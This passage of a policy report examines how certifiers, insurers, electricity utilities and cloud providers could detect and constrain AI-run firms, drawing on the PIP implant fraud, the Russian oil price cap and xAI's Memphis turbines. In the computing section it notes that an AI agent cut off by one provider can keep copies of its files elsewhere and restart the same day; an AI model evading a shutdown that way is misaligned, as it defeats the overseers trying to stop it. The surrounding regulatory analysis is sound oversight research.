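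Documents from other companies are better evidence. A certifier could ask NuSil directly how much gel it had sold to PIP, and the agent couldn't alter NuSil's books. A tax office with electronic invoices like Mexico's would also hold the invoice for the industrial silicone. An owner could set up a false supplier to get round this, but the certifier could insist on a supplier it already knew.

Buying samples makes it possible to test the product itself. The buyer should get them from shops or hospitals and cover the whole range, since some of PIP's models apparently contained the right gel. For the heater, this is affordable, since 20 of them cost $1,000, plus the laboratory's fee. A test would show whether the heaters overheat, even if the paperwork looks good.

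A factory visit shows what the firm actually keeps in stock, and machines can't easily hide a row of silicone drums from an inspector who arrives unannounced. But if nobody works there, nobody can take photographs or email the agency afterwards, and people who did this mattered a great deal in the PIP case. An automated factory should therefore get more surprise visits than an ordinary one, and inspectors should take samples from the production line themselves. The heater importer is in a better position because its supplier in China still has workers who know which thermostat they fit.

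### A responsible person in the EU

A European inspector can't easily visit a factory in China, so the EU also requires most consumer products to have a responsible person established in the EU. This rule has covered products such as electrical goods, toys and radio equipment since July 2021, and nearly all other consumer products since December 2024. The responsible person can be a company, such as the maker, the importer, an authorised representative or, if none of these is in the EU, the warehouse company that stores and ships the goods. The responsible person's name and address must appear on the product, its packaging, the parcel or an accompanying document.

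The responsible person must confirm that the maker has drawn up the declaration and technical file, give them to the authorities on request, and report any danger and help fix it. It learns much more about the heater than a Delaware registered agent learns about a company, but it generally doesn't have to test an electrical product like this one. Many firms sell this service, and a careless one could sign up hundreds of automated firms after checking only that each had sent the right files.

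A medical device maker outside the EU needs a representative that shares its liability for defective devices, which gives the representative a stronger reason to check on the maker. Device makers must also have a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, whom small companies can hire from outside. This is one of the few product rules that would put a human expert in or near an automated firm.

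The United States requires less. An applicant for FCC approval must name an American agent to receive legal papers. In 2024, the FCC proposed the maximum penalties against a Chinese maker of doorbell cameras for false certifications, after finding that the company had apparently given a false address for its agent.

### Who owns the laboratory

The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025), a rule adopted in May, excludes laboratories and certifiers if a prohibited owner, such as a foreign adversary's government or a company on certain US security lists, holds 10% or more. It also covers laboratories that test products so that the maker can declare its own compliance. By the end of April 2026, the FCC had refused or withdrawn recognition of 23 laboratories, according to the FCC (2026), and it has since gone further.

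| Date | What the FCC decided |
| --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Faster reviews of some new technologies tested in the United States or partner countries; laboratories must report how many testing staff they have and where |
| July 2026 | Online marketplaces must list the FCC number of certified devices; proposed stricter rules for makers' own declarations |
| October 2026 | No recognition for any laboratory in China, or in other countries without a reciprocal agreement, from December 2028 |

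LexBlog (2026) describes the July measures. The October vote was unanimous, according to Neenan's *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (2026). The ban will be expensive to carry out. The FCC's chairman said that laboratories in China tested 82% of electronics in 2025 and American ones about 4% (The Express Tribune, *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, 2026). China's commerce ministry says the ban will raise costs and delay products, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to revoke FCC restrictions on China-based testing, certification bodies* (2026).

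The FCC is worried mainly about spying and stolen designs. Its rules would do little against a fraud like PIP's, because a carefully chosen sample would mislead an honest laboratory in Ohio as easily as one in Shenzhen. They could help if an owner secretly controlled both an automated firm and the laboratory that tests its products. Laboratories must report every owner with 5% or more, so an investigator could compare those names with a record of the firm's owners, if one exists.

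An internet-connected version of the heater would need FCC certification for its radio. The certifier would check whether the radio interferes with other equipment, but not whether the heater catches fire or who runs the company that sells it. Under the new rule on staff, the FCC will know how many people work on tests at the laboratory, but the rule doesn't cover staff at the heater company.

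## Insurance: Russian oil tankers and the new AI exclusions

TÜV Rheinland spent years in court arguing that it owed PIP's patients nothing. A liability insurer can less easily argue that, because it has promised to pay for harm its customer causes. It therefore has a direct financial reason to find out whether the heater importer's heaters catch fire, and to refuse to insure the importer if they do.

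The largest test of insurance as a chokepoint is the cap on Russian oil prices. Since December 2022, Western governments have let their insurers cover a cargo of Russian oil only if it was sold below a set price. Many tanker owners responded by leaving those insurers. American insurers began to exclude losses caused by AI from their policies in 2026, so some automated firms may soon have to choose between poor cover and no cover.

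### How an insurer regulates

An insurer would ask the heater importer what it sells, who makes it and what claims it has had. It could insist on a test report, send an inspector to the factory, charge more to cover a heater that doesn't switch off when it falls over, or refuse cover. It could also refuse to pay a claim if the importer changed the thermostat without saying so. *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) lists seven such activities, including research and dealings with public regulators.

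*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that private insurers sometimes have better information than governments and could do more to make people careful. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) mentions insurers that charged too little to win customers, and others that encouraged customers to comply superficially or hide information. Insurance can also make a firm more careless, because the insurer pays for its accidents.

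An insurer's refusal to provide cover can lead a city to close its police force. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2016) explains that American cities buy liability insurance for their officers, often including cover for assault, and that insurers then try to prevent claims. In 2010 Maywood, a small Californian city, lost its cover largely because of claims against its police, so it disbanded the force and hired the county sheriff instead.

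Maywood had property and tax revenue to lose, but a firm with few assets can carry on uninsured unless somebody requires it to have cover. *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate* (Logue 2015) gives the examples of mortgage lenders, most US states for drivers, and some professions. No general US law requires the heater importer to insure its products, but Amazon asks sellers for $1 million of liability cover once they sell more than $10,000 in a month. The importer would pass that threshold with its 201st heater of the month. If it sold from its own website instead, probably nobody would require it to have cover.

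### A price condition on tanker insurance

An international convention requires any ship carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil to have insurance against spills. Most tankers are insured by the International Group of P&I Clubs, a set of mutual insurers that shipowners own jointly. (P&I, or protection and indemnity, insurance covers liability for spills, collisions and wrecks.) According to Brookings' *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade*, the International Group insured 90% of the world's ships by capacity, and all its members were American, European or Japanese. A few allied governments therefore controlled insurance that nearly every tanker needed.

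Russia supplied 11 to 13% of the world's oil, and PISM notes that the allies feared shortages if they banned shipping services completely, so they set a price limit instead. From 5 December 2022, Western insurers, shipowners and other service companies could handle Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. According to Lin (2026), in *Seaborne trade in Russian oil under G7 price cap*, the limit is now $44.10 in the EU, Britain and Canada and $47.60 in Japan, but still $60 in the United States.

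The EU meant its limit to follow market prices. The European Commission's *Commission Notice related to the Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/124* (2026) describes a calculation repeated every six months and based on 22 weeks of prices. But in July 2026, after war in the Middle East pushed prices up, the EU froze the limit for a year. It would otherwise have risen by more than $10, S&P Global reports.

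Insurers had no good way to apply the condition. They don't see the sale, so they rely on signed statements from shipowners and traders. The International Group told a British inquiry that insurers couldn't check whether traders were keeping to the cap, which it called "increasingly unenforceable" (Air Freight News' *Key insurer says Russia oil price cap increasingly unenforceable*).

Sellers can also move part of the oil's price to another line of the invoice. Russian crude often sells at a price that includes shipping and insurance, and S&P Global points out that a high shipping charge makes the oil's price look lower. In 2026 it put the cost of shipping from the Black Sea to India, a common voyage, at about $73 a tonne, or roughly $10 a barrel. Suppose an Indian refinery pays $75 a barrel on delivery. After subtracting $10 for shipping, the oil cost about $65, above every country's limit.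 If the invoice lists shipping at $31, the oil appears to cost $44, and the insurer can cover the voyage.

An insurer that required a person to supervise an automated firm's agents would have much the same problem, because it would have to rely on a signed statement that someone was supervising them.

### Where the tankers went

The table shows the share of Russia's seaborne oil that travelled on tankers with a Western owner, manager, flag or International Group insurer. The shares come from monthly volumes in *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues, 2026).

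| April 2022 | November 2022 | December 2022 | December 2023 | September 2024 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 72% | 65% | 49% | 32% | 46% |

Part of the fall came before the cap, as companies left the Russian trade after the invasion of Ukraine, but the cap seems to have sped it up. *Russia is increasingly using its own tankers to beat EU sanctions* (Lee, 2023) reported that European-owned ships had carried about half the cargoes from Russia's main western ports, and that their share fell to 30% within six weeks. *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) puts the Western share at 37% for October 2026.

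Western insurance covers a smaller share of crude than these totals suggest. In November 2025, ships with International Group cover carried 21% of Russia's crude and 66% of its oil products, according to *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2025).

Western companies respond to the condition. When the price of Russian crude rose above the cap in March 2026, their share of crude exports fell to 20.3%, a ten-month low (Lin 2026, *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap*). The price dropped below the cap in early July, and their share that month was the highest in a year (Lin). But an owner who doesn't want to meet the condition can change insurers. After governments required more detailed statements about prices in February 2024, the share of tankers at Russian ports with International Group insurance fell to 39%, the lowest since the cap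 began, according to Lloyd's List's *Record volumes of Russian oil shipped outside the West’s reach*.

The International Group says about 800 tankers left its cover. Many joined the shadow fleet, ships that carry Russian oil with no Western owner, manager, flag or insurer. Hilgenstock and colleagues counted 176 of these ships at work in June 2026, and 94% were more than 15 years old. Russian companies insured 48. The researchers could identify no Russian policy for the other 128, though some may have been insured elsewhere. An earlier study, KSE (2025), found no insurance information for 36.5% of the world's tankers, so a missing record doesn't prove that a ship is uninsured.

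Some insurance certificates were worthless. In 2025 Norway's financial regulator ordered Ro Marine, which had issued certificates to tankers in this trade, to stop selling ship insurance without a licence.

The cost of losing Western insurance is hard to separate from the cost of other sanctions. After the United States sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies in October 2025, a consultancy quoted by The Moscow Times (2025) expected shipping costs to rise by 10 to 15%, or $1 to $1.50 a barrel if shipping costs $10 a barrel. A shipbroker told S&P Global that a growing number of the fleet's nearly 1,000 ships were idle. Russia could afford these costs. Wickenden reports that its income from fossil fuel exports reached €754 million a day in October 2026, the highest since December 2022, mainly because prices were high.

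The lesson applies only partly to automated firms. Russia had its own insurers, a government behind them and billions of dollars at stake, and a small importer has none of these. But the importer also needs far less insurance than a tanker does. It needs only one certificate showing $1 million of coverage to satisfy a marketplace, and somebody abroad would probably sell it one cheaply.

### What ports and navies did

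A rule that ships must be insured works only if somebody checks the papers and decides which insurers are good enough. India, one of the largest buyers of Russian oil, has approved several Russian insurers for tankers that call at its ports. Coastal states have less power over ships that are only passing by. Germany and Sweden began asking passing tankers for their insurance details in July 2025, but ships have a right of passage, and a doubtful policy is generally not enough reason to stop one.

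Navies have mostly checked flags, because international law lets a warship board a vessel that may have no nationality. EU forces had carried out six such inspections by the end of August 2026 (Schuler, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). In November they boarded the *Midag* in the Mediterranean, confirmed that its flag was false and let it sail on (The Insider, *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker*, 2026). In the Arabian Sea they found that the *Soufia1* had no nationality and released it too (gCaptain, *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding*, 2026).

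Britain went further in June, when Royal Marines boarded the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel and the government seized it (The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026)). The *Smyrtos* was one of the 48 tankers with Russian insurance.

Shipowners adapted to the boardings by switching to Russian flags. In the year to October 2026, the number of shadow vessels with false flags fell from 112 to 40, while the share of the shadow fleet's oil carried by Russian-flagged tankers rose from 6% to 47%. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* attributes the change to the growing risk of detention and to other countries' registries turning these ships away. A Russian flag makes clear which government is responsible for a ship, but does little to improve its insurance. Of 82 Russian-flagged tankers on export voyages in early 2026, KSE Institute (2026)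 could verify Western cover for only one.

The EU is now pursuing the replacement insurers. In November it sanctioned some of them, along with shipowners and managers (Schuler, *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*, 2026). The Commission has also proposed banning tankers insured in Russia, but *EU Proposes Ban on Russia-Insured Oil Tankers* (FleetLeaks, 2026) notes that it hasn't defined what counts as insured in Russia and that all 27 members must agree. On 4 December, about 40 countries met in Paris to discuss sanctions on anyone who provides flags, insurance or port services to ships taking fuel to Russia (MarineLink, *Ukraine Allies Weigh Sanctions on Oil Shipments to Russia*, 2026).

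If an uninsured tanker broke up off Denmark, the victims would still get some money. International funds, financed by companies that receive oil, can pay up to about $1 billion for a spill in a country that has joined the most generous scheme. No comparable fund exists for people harmed by an automated firm.

### The AI exclusions

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability insurance, the ordinary business policy that pays when a firm's product injures someone or damages property.

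| Exclusion | What it removes |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", such as libel |
| CG 40 48 | Only personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Injury and damage under separate policies for products sold and work completed |

According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition of generative AI covers any learning system "with the ability to create content or responses". An AI agent built on a language model clearly fits that definition.

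The first exclusion removes little cover from a company whose staff use a chatbot to write advertisements, but it could remove nearly all of the heater importer's cover. The importer's AI agents chose the factory, accepted the thermostat and wrote the safety instructions, so after a fire the insurer could argue that the damage arose from generative AI. The importer would reply that the thermostat caused it. American courts usually read unclear exclusions in the customer's favour, but many also read "arising out of" very broadly, and a firm in which AI makes every decision would have about the weakest case for cover.

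It is unclear how many policies now contain these exclusions. In July, a lawyer told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026) that insurers were increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use them. Insurers that get permission may not add the exclusion to every policy. Insurance News expected this year's renewals to give the first real indication of how common the exclusions are. Most business policies last a year, so nearly all have come up for renewal since January, and better figures should follow soon.

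Marketplaces may not notice an AI exclusion, because the standard American certificate of insurance shows how much cover a firm has but usually not what the policy excludes. The importer could send Amazon a genuine certificate for $1 million from a respectable insurer, even though the policy would cover almost nothing that the importer's AI agents do. To check, a marketplace could ask the insurer to confirm in writing that the policy has no AI exclusion.

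### Cover sold against a standard

Insurers treated hacking in a similar way. According to the law firm Fenwick, ordinary policies at first did not mention it, then excluded it, and separate cyber policies filled the gap. The same is beginning to happen with AI. Since 2025, the Canadian company Armilla has sold policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, that pay out if an AI system performs much worse than it did when Armilla first assessed it.

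The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, arranges cover for AI agents that meet its own standard, AIUC-1. An auditor examines the developer's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data or do something harmful. They repeat the tests at least every three months, more often than TÜV visited PIP. The insurers behind the policy lose money if the tests miss something.

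But the tests cover only the agent, not the business it runs. An agent that never leaks a customer's address might still buy the cheaper thermostat. Its owner can also change its instructions the day after a test. An insurer covering automated firms would also need to look at what they sell.

Trout works for AIUC, although the company didn't pay for the research. According to the article, insurance reduces harm most when the accident would be catastrophic, the victims aren't customers and the firm couldn't pay for the damage. Insurance against faulty products would probably help much less, in the article's view, because unhappy customers already punish careless sellers. That seems right for an established brand, but a heater firm that exists for three months has no reputation to lose, so insurance could help more there than the general rule suggests.

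Trout wants governments to make the developers of the most advanced AI systems insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised mutual, like the shipowners' clubs. Developers could not use an insurer they own. The law would apply to the company that built the importer's agents, but not to the importer.

### Does refusal stop the firm?

Suppose the importer has $200,000 in assets, no debts and a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million warehouse fire. The expected damage is $20,000 a year, so full coverage would have to cost at least that much. But as with fines, the importer can lose only what it has. Its own expected loss without insurance is $2,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy the policy.

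Now suppose a better thermostat costs an extra $1 for each of 2,000 heaters and halves the risk of fire. An insured importer could spend $2,000 on the thermostats and save about $10,000 on its premium, if the insurer knows about them. An uninsured importer would save $1,000, less than the thermostats cost.

Compulsory insurance can therefore make this firm safer, but where cover is voluntary, an insurer's refusal leaves victims worse off. The importer keeps selling the same heaters, and after a fire the warehouse owner collects at most $200,000, when a $1 million policy that paid could have raised that to $1.2 million. If the importer sells through a marketplace that requires cover, the refusal stops its sales there.

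Motor insurance is the best-known example of making everybody buy cover.

| | Motor insurance in the UK | General business liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it an offence to be uninsured? | Yes | Usually not |
| Who checks? | Police cameras compare number plates with a database of policies | A marketplace, landlord or customer, if it wants to |
| What happens to an uninsured vehicle or firm? | Police can seize the vehicle | It carries on |
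| Who pays the victim? | A bureau that all motor insurers finance | The firm, if it has any money |

Even motor insurance has gaps. Nearly every US state requires it, yet about one American driver in seven has none.

The law makes most businesses buy one kind of insurance, which covers injuries to their workers. Britain requires it, and nearly every US state has a similar rule. An automated firm with no employees doesn't have to buy even that.

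American trucking is a closer model. A company that carries ordinary freight between states generally needs at least $750,000 of liability cover. Its insurer files proof of cover directly with the federal regulator and must give 30 days' notice before cancelling, after which the regulator can withdraw the company's right to operate. Policies also carry a standard clause that makes the insurer pay injured members of the public even if the policy excludes the accident. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the trucking company.

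The same two rules for automated firms would deal with both misleading certificates and AI exclusions. But insurers that couldn't rely on exclusions might refuse to cover any of these firms, even careful ones, and compulsory cover would then work as a ban. Some trucking companies also reopen under a new name after the regulator shuts them down.

US states supervise insurers and review their policy wording, so a state regulator could reject the AI exclusions for certain businesses or require insurance certificates to mention them. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority oversees insurers' finances and the FCA oversees their conduct, while EU countries have their own supervisors. None of these regulators can generally make a business buy insurance, which takes a legislature or a body that controls a licence. Delaware's sandbox committee could probably require AI-run companies to carry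 insurance as well as minimum capital. Since *Vullo*, an official who privately urged insurers to drop such companies would have a weaker legal position, at least if a company published opinions.

A law that applied only to AI-run firms would give them a reason to hide that AI runs them. A legislature could instead require everyone who imports electric heaters to carry liability insurance. Customs already asks for a bond before it releases a container, and could ask for proof of insurance at the same time. Importers run by people would have to comply too, but most of those that sell through Amazon already have it.

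## Electricity and computing: the Memphis turbines and Texas's law on large users

An automated firm can trade without insurance, but its AI agents run on computers, which need electricity. What an electricity supplier learns about a firm depends mainly on how much power the firm uses.

### From a shop to a data centre

The table below is based on rough assumptions about three businesses and on an average American home using a constant 1.25 kilowatts (kW). A megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kW.

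| Business | Assumptions | Average power | Equivalent in homes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small AI-run shop | Lights, a fridge, air conditioning, a till | 2.5 kW | 2 |
| Robot factory | 200 robots at 2 kW, 100 machine tools at 20 kW, 600 kW for cooling and compressed air | 3 MW | 2,400 |
| Large data centre | 100,000 AI chips at 1.5 kW each, including cooling | 150 MW | 120,000 |

A utility has no reason to notice the shop, because the agent that manages it runs in somebody else's data centre and probably adds less than 1 kW to that building's electricity demand. The heater importer has no meter for a utility to read. An AI agent signed the electricity contract for Andon Labs' café, but the utility could not have told that from the café's meter readings.

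The factory's demand for power would stand out locally. A neighbourhood power line often carries around 10 MW, so the utility's engineers would want a list of the machines before connecting another 3 MW. They might later notice that the factory uses as much power at three in the morning as at noon, but this wouldn't show that robots had replaced people. An ordinary factory with a night shift has the same pattern, and a machine tool draws the same power whether a robot or a person loads it.

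A data centre this size can't connect to the grid without the utility noticing, because it needs its own substation and may also need new lines or power stations, which can take years.

A utility that notices a customer still has little power over it. American utilities generally have to serve anyone in their area who pays and meets the technical rules. They can disconnect a customer for unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, but not because the heaters it sells catch fire. So the electricity company can observe most firms, but the law mostly prevents it from stopping them. Legislators have started to add conditions only for the very largest users.

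### Texas's 75 MW threshold

Texas passed the best-known of these laws, Senate Bill 6, in 2025. Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025) explains that the law took effect on 20 June and covers users with a peak demand of 75 MW or more. That threshold is half the demand of the data centre in the table and 25 times that of the robot factory. The Public Utility Commission of Texas can set a lower one.

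Texas passed the law in response to a sharp rise in requests to connect to the grid. In October 2025, customers waiting to connect to the main Texas grid wanted 205,000 MW, up from 56,000 MW a year earlier, and data centres accounted for 70% of the total, according to *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas* (Brown, Gerbas and Irvin, 2025). Texans had never used more than about 85,000 MW at once. Many of the planned data centres will never be built, partly because developers ask several utilities to power the same project and choose the quickest.

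The law therefore makes a large user disclose whether it has a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to change or drop this one. According to a Texas Legislature analysis of a late draft, the user may leave out or anonymise commercially sensitive details. Large users must also pay for a study of their connection, show that they control the land, and report backup generators that could carry at least half of their demand. These requirements help show whether a project is real, but they don't make the user disclose who ultimately owns the data centre or what its computers will do.

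Three bodies share the decision to disconnect large users. The commission writes the rules, the grid operator ERCOT declares an emergency when power runs short, and the local utility makes the cuts. Utility Dive reports that data centres and other large users that aren't critical must accept cuts in emergencies severe enough for utilities to black out ordinary customers. Under a separate voluntary scheme, large users reduce their demand or switch to backup generators on request. McGuireWoods says the law leaves the commission a lot of discretion over the details.

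Texas will be able to switch off new data centres remotely, but only when electricity is short. Officials would need a new law to do so because a automated firm was dangerous. A data centre may have thousands of tenants, and cutting its power to stop one would also stop the others. If the backup generators started, all of them would keep running until the fuel ran out.

A developer can also stay under the threshold by building two 70 MW sites a few miles apart. The split would make almost no difference to AI agents that order stock and answer customers.

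### Federal orders, one grid at a time

ERCOT is largely outside federal control. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission in most of the rest of the country. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to consider national rules for connecting large users and suggested a threshold of 20 MW.

FERC has mostly worked grid by grid. According to its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026), the commission told PJM, the largest US grid operator, in December 2025 to write transparent rules for large users that share a site with a power station. In January 2026 it approved another operator's scheme for large users. In June it ordered grid operators to justify their current terms or change them. Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) explains that these orders set no single national tariff, but they do describe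 what FERC expects each operator's terms to cover.

The orders are about connecting large users without making the grid less reliable or raising other customers' bills. A grid operator can comply fully without learning anything about a data centre's tenants. The orders also don't cover every utility, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility that supplies Memphis and doesn't belong to any of these grids.

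### Counting turbines in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has plenty of employees. But in Memphis it did what a large automated firm might do if the grid were too slow, and generated its own power. In June 2024 the local chamber of commerce announced that xAI would build a data centre in the city, later called Colossus 1, and xAI soon began installing gas turbines there.

A firm that generates its own power doesn't have to wait for the utility, but it needs a permit from an air regulator to burn gas on this scale. The Clean Air Act requires this permit before anyone builds or runs a major source of pollution. The permit limits emissions and requires good pollution controls.

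The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* gives a timeline from the perspective of the residents and groups that opposed the turbines. Residents noticed the turbines first. In August 2024 the law centre asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits, and the department had none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

Aerial photographs taken for the law centre on 9 April 2025 showed 35 turbines at the site. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, then said that only 15 were running. Ordinary photographs can't settle that, but thermal images can help because the hot exhaust of a running turbine looks bright in them. Thermal images from a second flight on 24 April showed that more than 30 turbines were hot.

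The flight was an unusually good outside check because it needed no warrant and no employee to talk, and xAI could hardly hide the turbines' exhaust from an aircraft. Its main weakness is that it showed only what was happening during the flight. The same method would show whether a robot factory was running, but not what it was making.

The county approved the permit for 15 turbines in July 2025 and considered temporary turbines exempt from permits. Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) counted at least 24 turbines in a satellite image taken the day before the approval. According to its timeline, xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after the NAACP, a civil rights group, threatened in June to sue. If so, the removal must have continued into July, and the threat of a lawsuit seems to have achieved more than the permit office did. The county's air pollution board later dismissed an appeal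 as moot.

### Across the state line

xAI's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, is close to the Mississippi border. The grid couldn't supply enough power on the company's schedule, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, so it installed turbines again, this time at an old power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi. The electricity crosses the border to Tennessee, but the pollution comes under a different state regulator.

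In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) accepted that trailer-mounted turbines staying for 12 months or less were "mobile sources" and needed no permit. A subsidiary called MZX Tech installed the first 18 in August. The law centre dates the first public sign of them to November, when neighbours complained about the noise.

The state published a full list of the turbines only in July 2026, in MDEQ's *Agreed Order* (2026) with MZX. The list gives each turbine's arrival date, so readers can check how far public knowledge lagged behind the arrivals.

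| When | What outsiders knew | Turbines on the later list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | There was a constant noise | 18 for most of the month |
| 14 April 2026 | At least 27, according to the NAACP's lawsuit | 37 |
| Early May 2026 | 46, from a regulator's emails | 58 by 9 May |
| 30 July 2026 | 69, from the order itself | 69 |

Gizmodo's *xAI Got Sued Over Its Gas Turbines* explains that the law centre had obtained those emails, between an MDEQ official and a consultancy, and shared them with a journalist. The regulator, too, often learned about new turbines late. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reports that the company added turbines without telling MDEQ in advance, and that MDEQ said the company didn't have to. Because MDEQ had exempted the turbines from a permit, it also didn't receive an application showing how many were coming.

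The 69 turbines had a capacity of about 1,775 MW, enough to power more than 1.4 million homes by Gaffney's estimate. Only 14 had catalysts to clean their exhaust. The others injected water to cool the flame, which generally reduces nitrogen oxides less than catalysts do.

In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency said that even portable turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, journalists from Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over Southaven and filmed turbines still running without permits.

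### What the regulators and the court did

MDEQ issued one permit, in March 2026, after a process of about seven months. It allowed MZX to build 41 permanent turbines with strict emission limits. Nobody had spoken in favour of the project at the public hearing three weeks earlier. The permit did not cover the trailers, and deliveries of the permanent turbines ran late.

The July order set a retirement date for every temporary turbine but let 13 of the 14 turbines with catalysts stay beyond 12 months. It also recorded MDEQ's agreement that running all 69 without permits had not broken Mississippi's rules. In return, MZX had to stop adding turbines, test the emissions of the 14, and report every two weeks which turbines it had switched off. A turbine that breaks the conditions loses its exemption immediately. Environmental groups quoted in the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out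 SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order* objected that the order would let the pollution continue for another year.

The NAACP had already sued in April under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private groups enforce the law. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that closing the plant would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's model, Grok, was one of only four advanced commercial models capable of national security work. A large automated firm that the government relied on might get similar help.

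On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled that the government couldn't end the case over the NAACP's objection, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that she found the plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts, and that MDEQ's view did not bind the court. The court still has to decide on liability and any penalty.

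The possible penalty is much smaller than the revenue the company may have gained by not waiting for a permit. An energy data firm cited by Gaffney estimates that AI data centres can earn $10 to $12 million a year for each megawatt. The 27 turbines in the lawsuit could produce at least 495 MW, so waiting seven months for a permit might have cost $2.9 to $3.5 billion in revenue. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $26 million over seven months for one continuing violation. If the court counted each turbine separately, the total would be roughly $700 million. Only part of the revenue would be profit, but a firm that expected only a fine would still have had a strong reason not to wait. An order to switch off the turbines would matter more, and the NAACP asked for a preliminary one in May.

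The company said it had shut down 11 turbines by the end of August, the number due by then (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). The schedule lets the other 58 run into December, but 16 of them must stop by the end of the year and the last by 14 July 2027. Musk has announced two more data centres at Southaven (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*). Harress adds that voters elsewhere rejected data centre projects in the November elections, and local votes and planning decisions could stop such projects earlier than an air permit does.

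A robot factory could generate its own power, as xAI did, on a smaller scale. It could meet a 3 MW demand with a few gas engines, which might need only a simpler permit, or with solar panels and batteries, which need no air permit. If the factory used gas, the pipeline company supplying it would still know how much it burned.

### What a computing provider knows

Few automated firms will need their own power plant, because most will rent computing over the internet from a cloud provider or pay an AI company to use its models.

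| Provider | What it learns about the heater importer | What it may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud provider | Account name, means of payment, network addresses, how much computing the firm uses and when | What the programs do, since contracts and encryption usually keep it out of the data |
| AI company | The agents' instructions, the documents they read and the answers they get | Whether the documents are true, and anything the agents do with another company's model |

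If one of the importer's agents read both the test report and the factory's new, lower price, the AI company's computers processed the two together, which no other outside body did. The company might therefore have been able to notice the cheaper thermostat before the heaters left China.

The AI company probably wouldn't have looked. AI companies use software to search for misuse such as fraud or malware, but a request to compare two thermostat prices resembles neither. Many business customers also have good reasons to insist on contracts that limit how long the provider keeps their data and who may read it. A law requiring AI companies to watch for dangerous products would make them read the correspondence of millions of honest firms. A narrower duty to keep records for a few months, and to hand them over under a court order, would be easier to defend.

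Electricity and computing providers can cut off a customer within minutes, which would stop a firm more completely than losing a bank account or a marketplace listing. The stoppage might not last, because an AI agent can keep a copy of its files with a second provider and start again there the same day.

### The 2024 proposal on identity checks

Banks must verify their customers' identities, but American cloud providers have no general duty to do so. Providers must still obey sanctions and export controls, and most ask for a working payment card. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed much stricter checks on foreign customers.

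Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) describes the proposed rule, which would have required cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one used their machines to train a large AI model. It would also have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict or ban customers from certain foreign jurisdictions. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) adds that each provider would have needed a written identification programme based on its own risks. Providers would have collected customers' names, addresses, payment details and network addresses, and identified the beneficial owners of companies.

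The Commerce Department was mainly worried about hackers who rent American machines to attack American targets. Its broad definition of a cloud service included services that speed up websites, relay traffic or look up website names, according to Slack, Duffy and colleagues in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. An automated firm uses several of these, so an investigator with one company's name might have found its machines, its website and perhaps other companies with the same owner.

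The proposal apparently never became a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI training reports. But the identity checks rest mainly on an earlier order, which Trump signed on the last full day of his first term, so the Commerce Department could probably still revive them.

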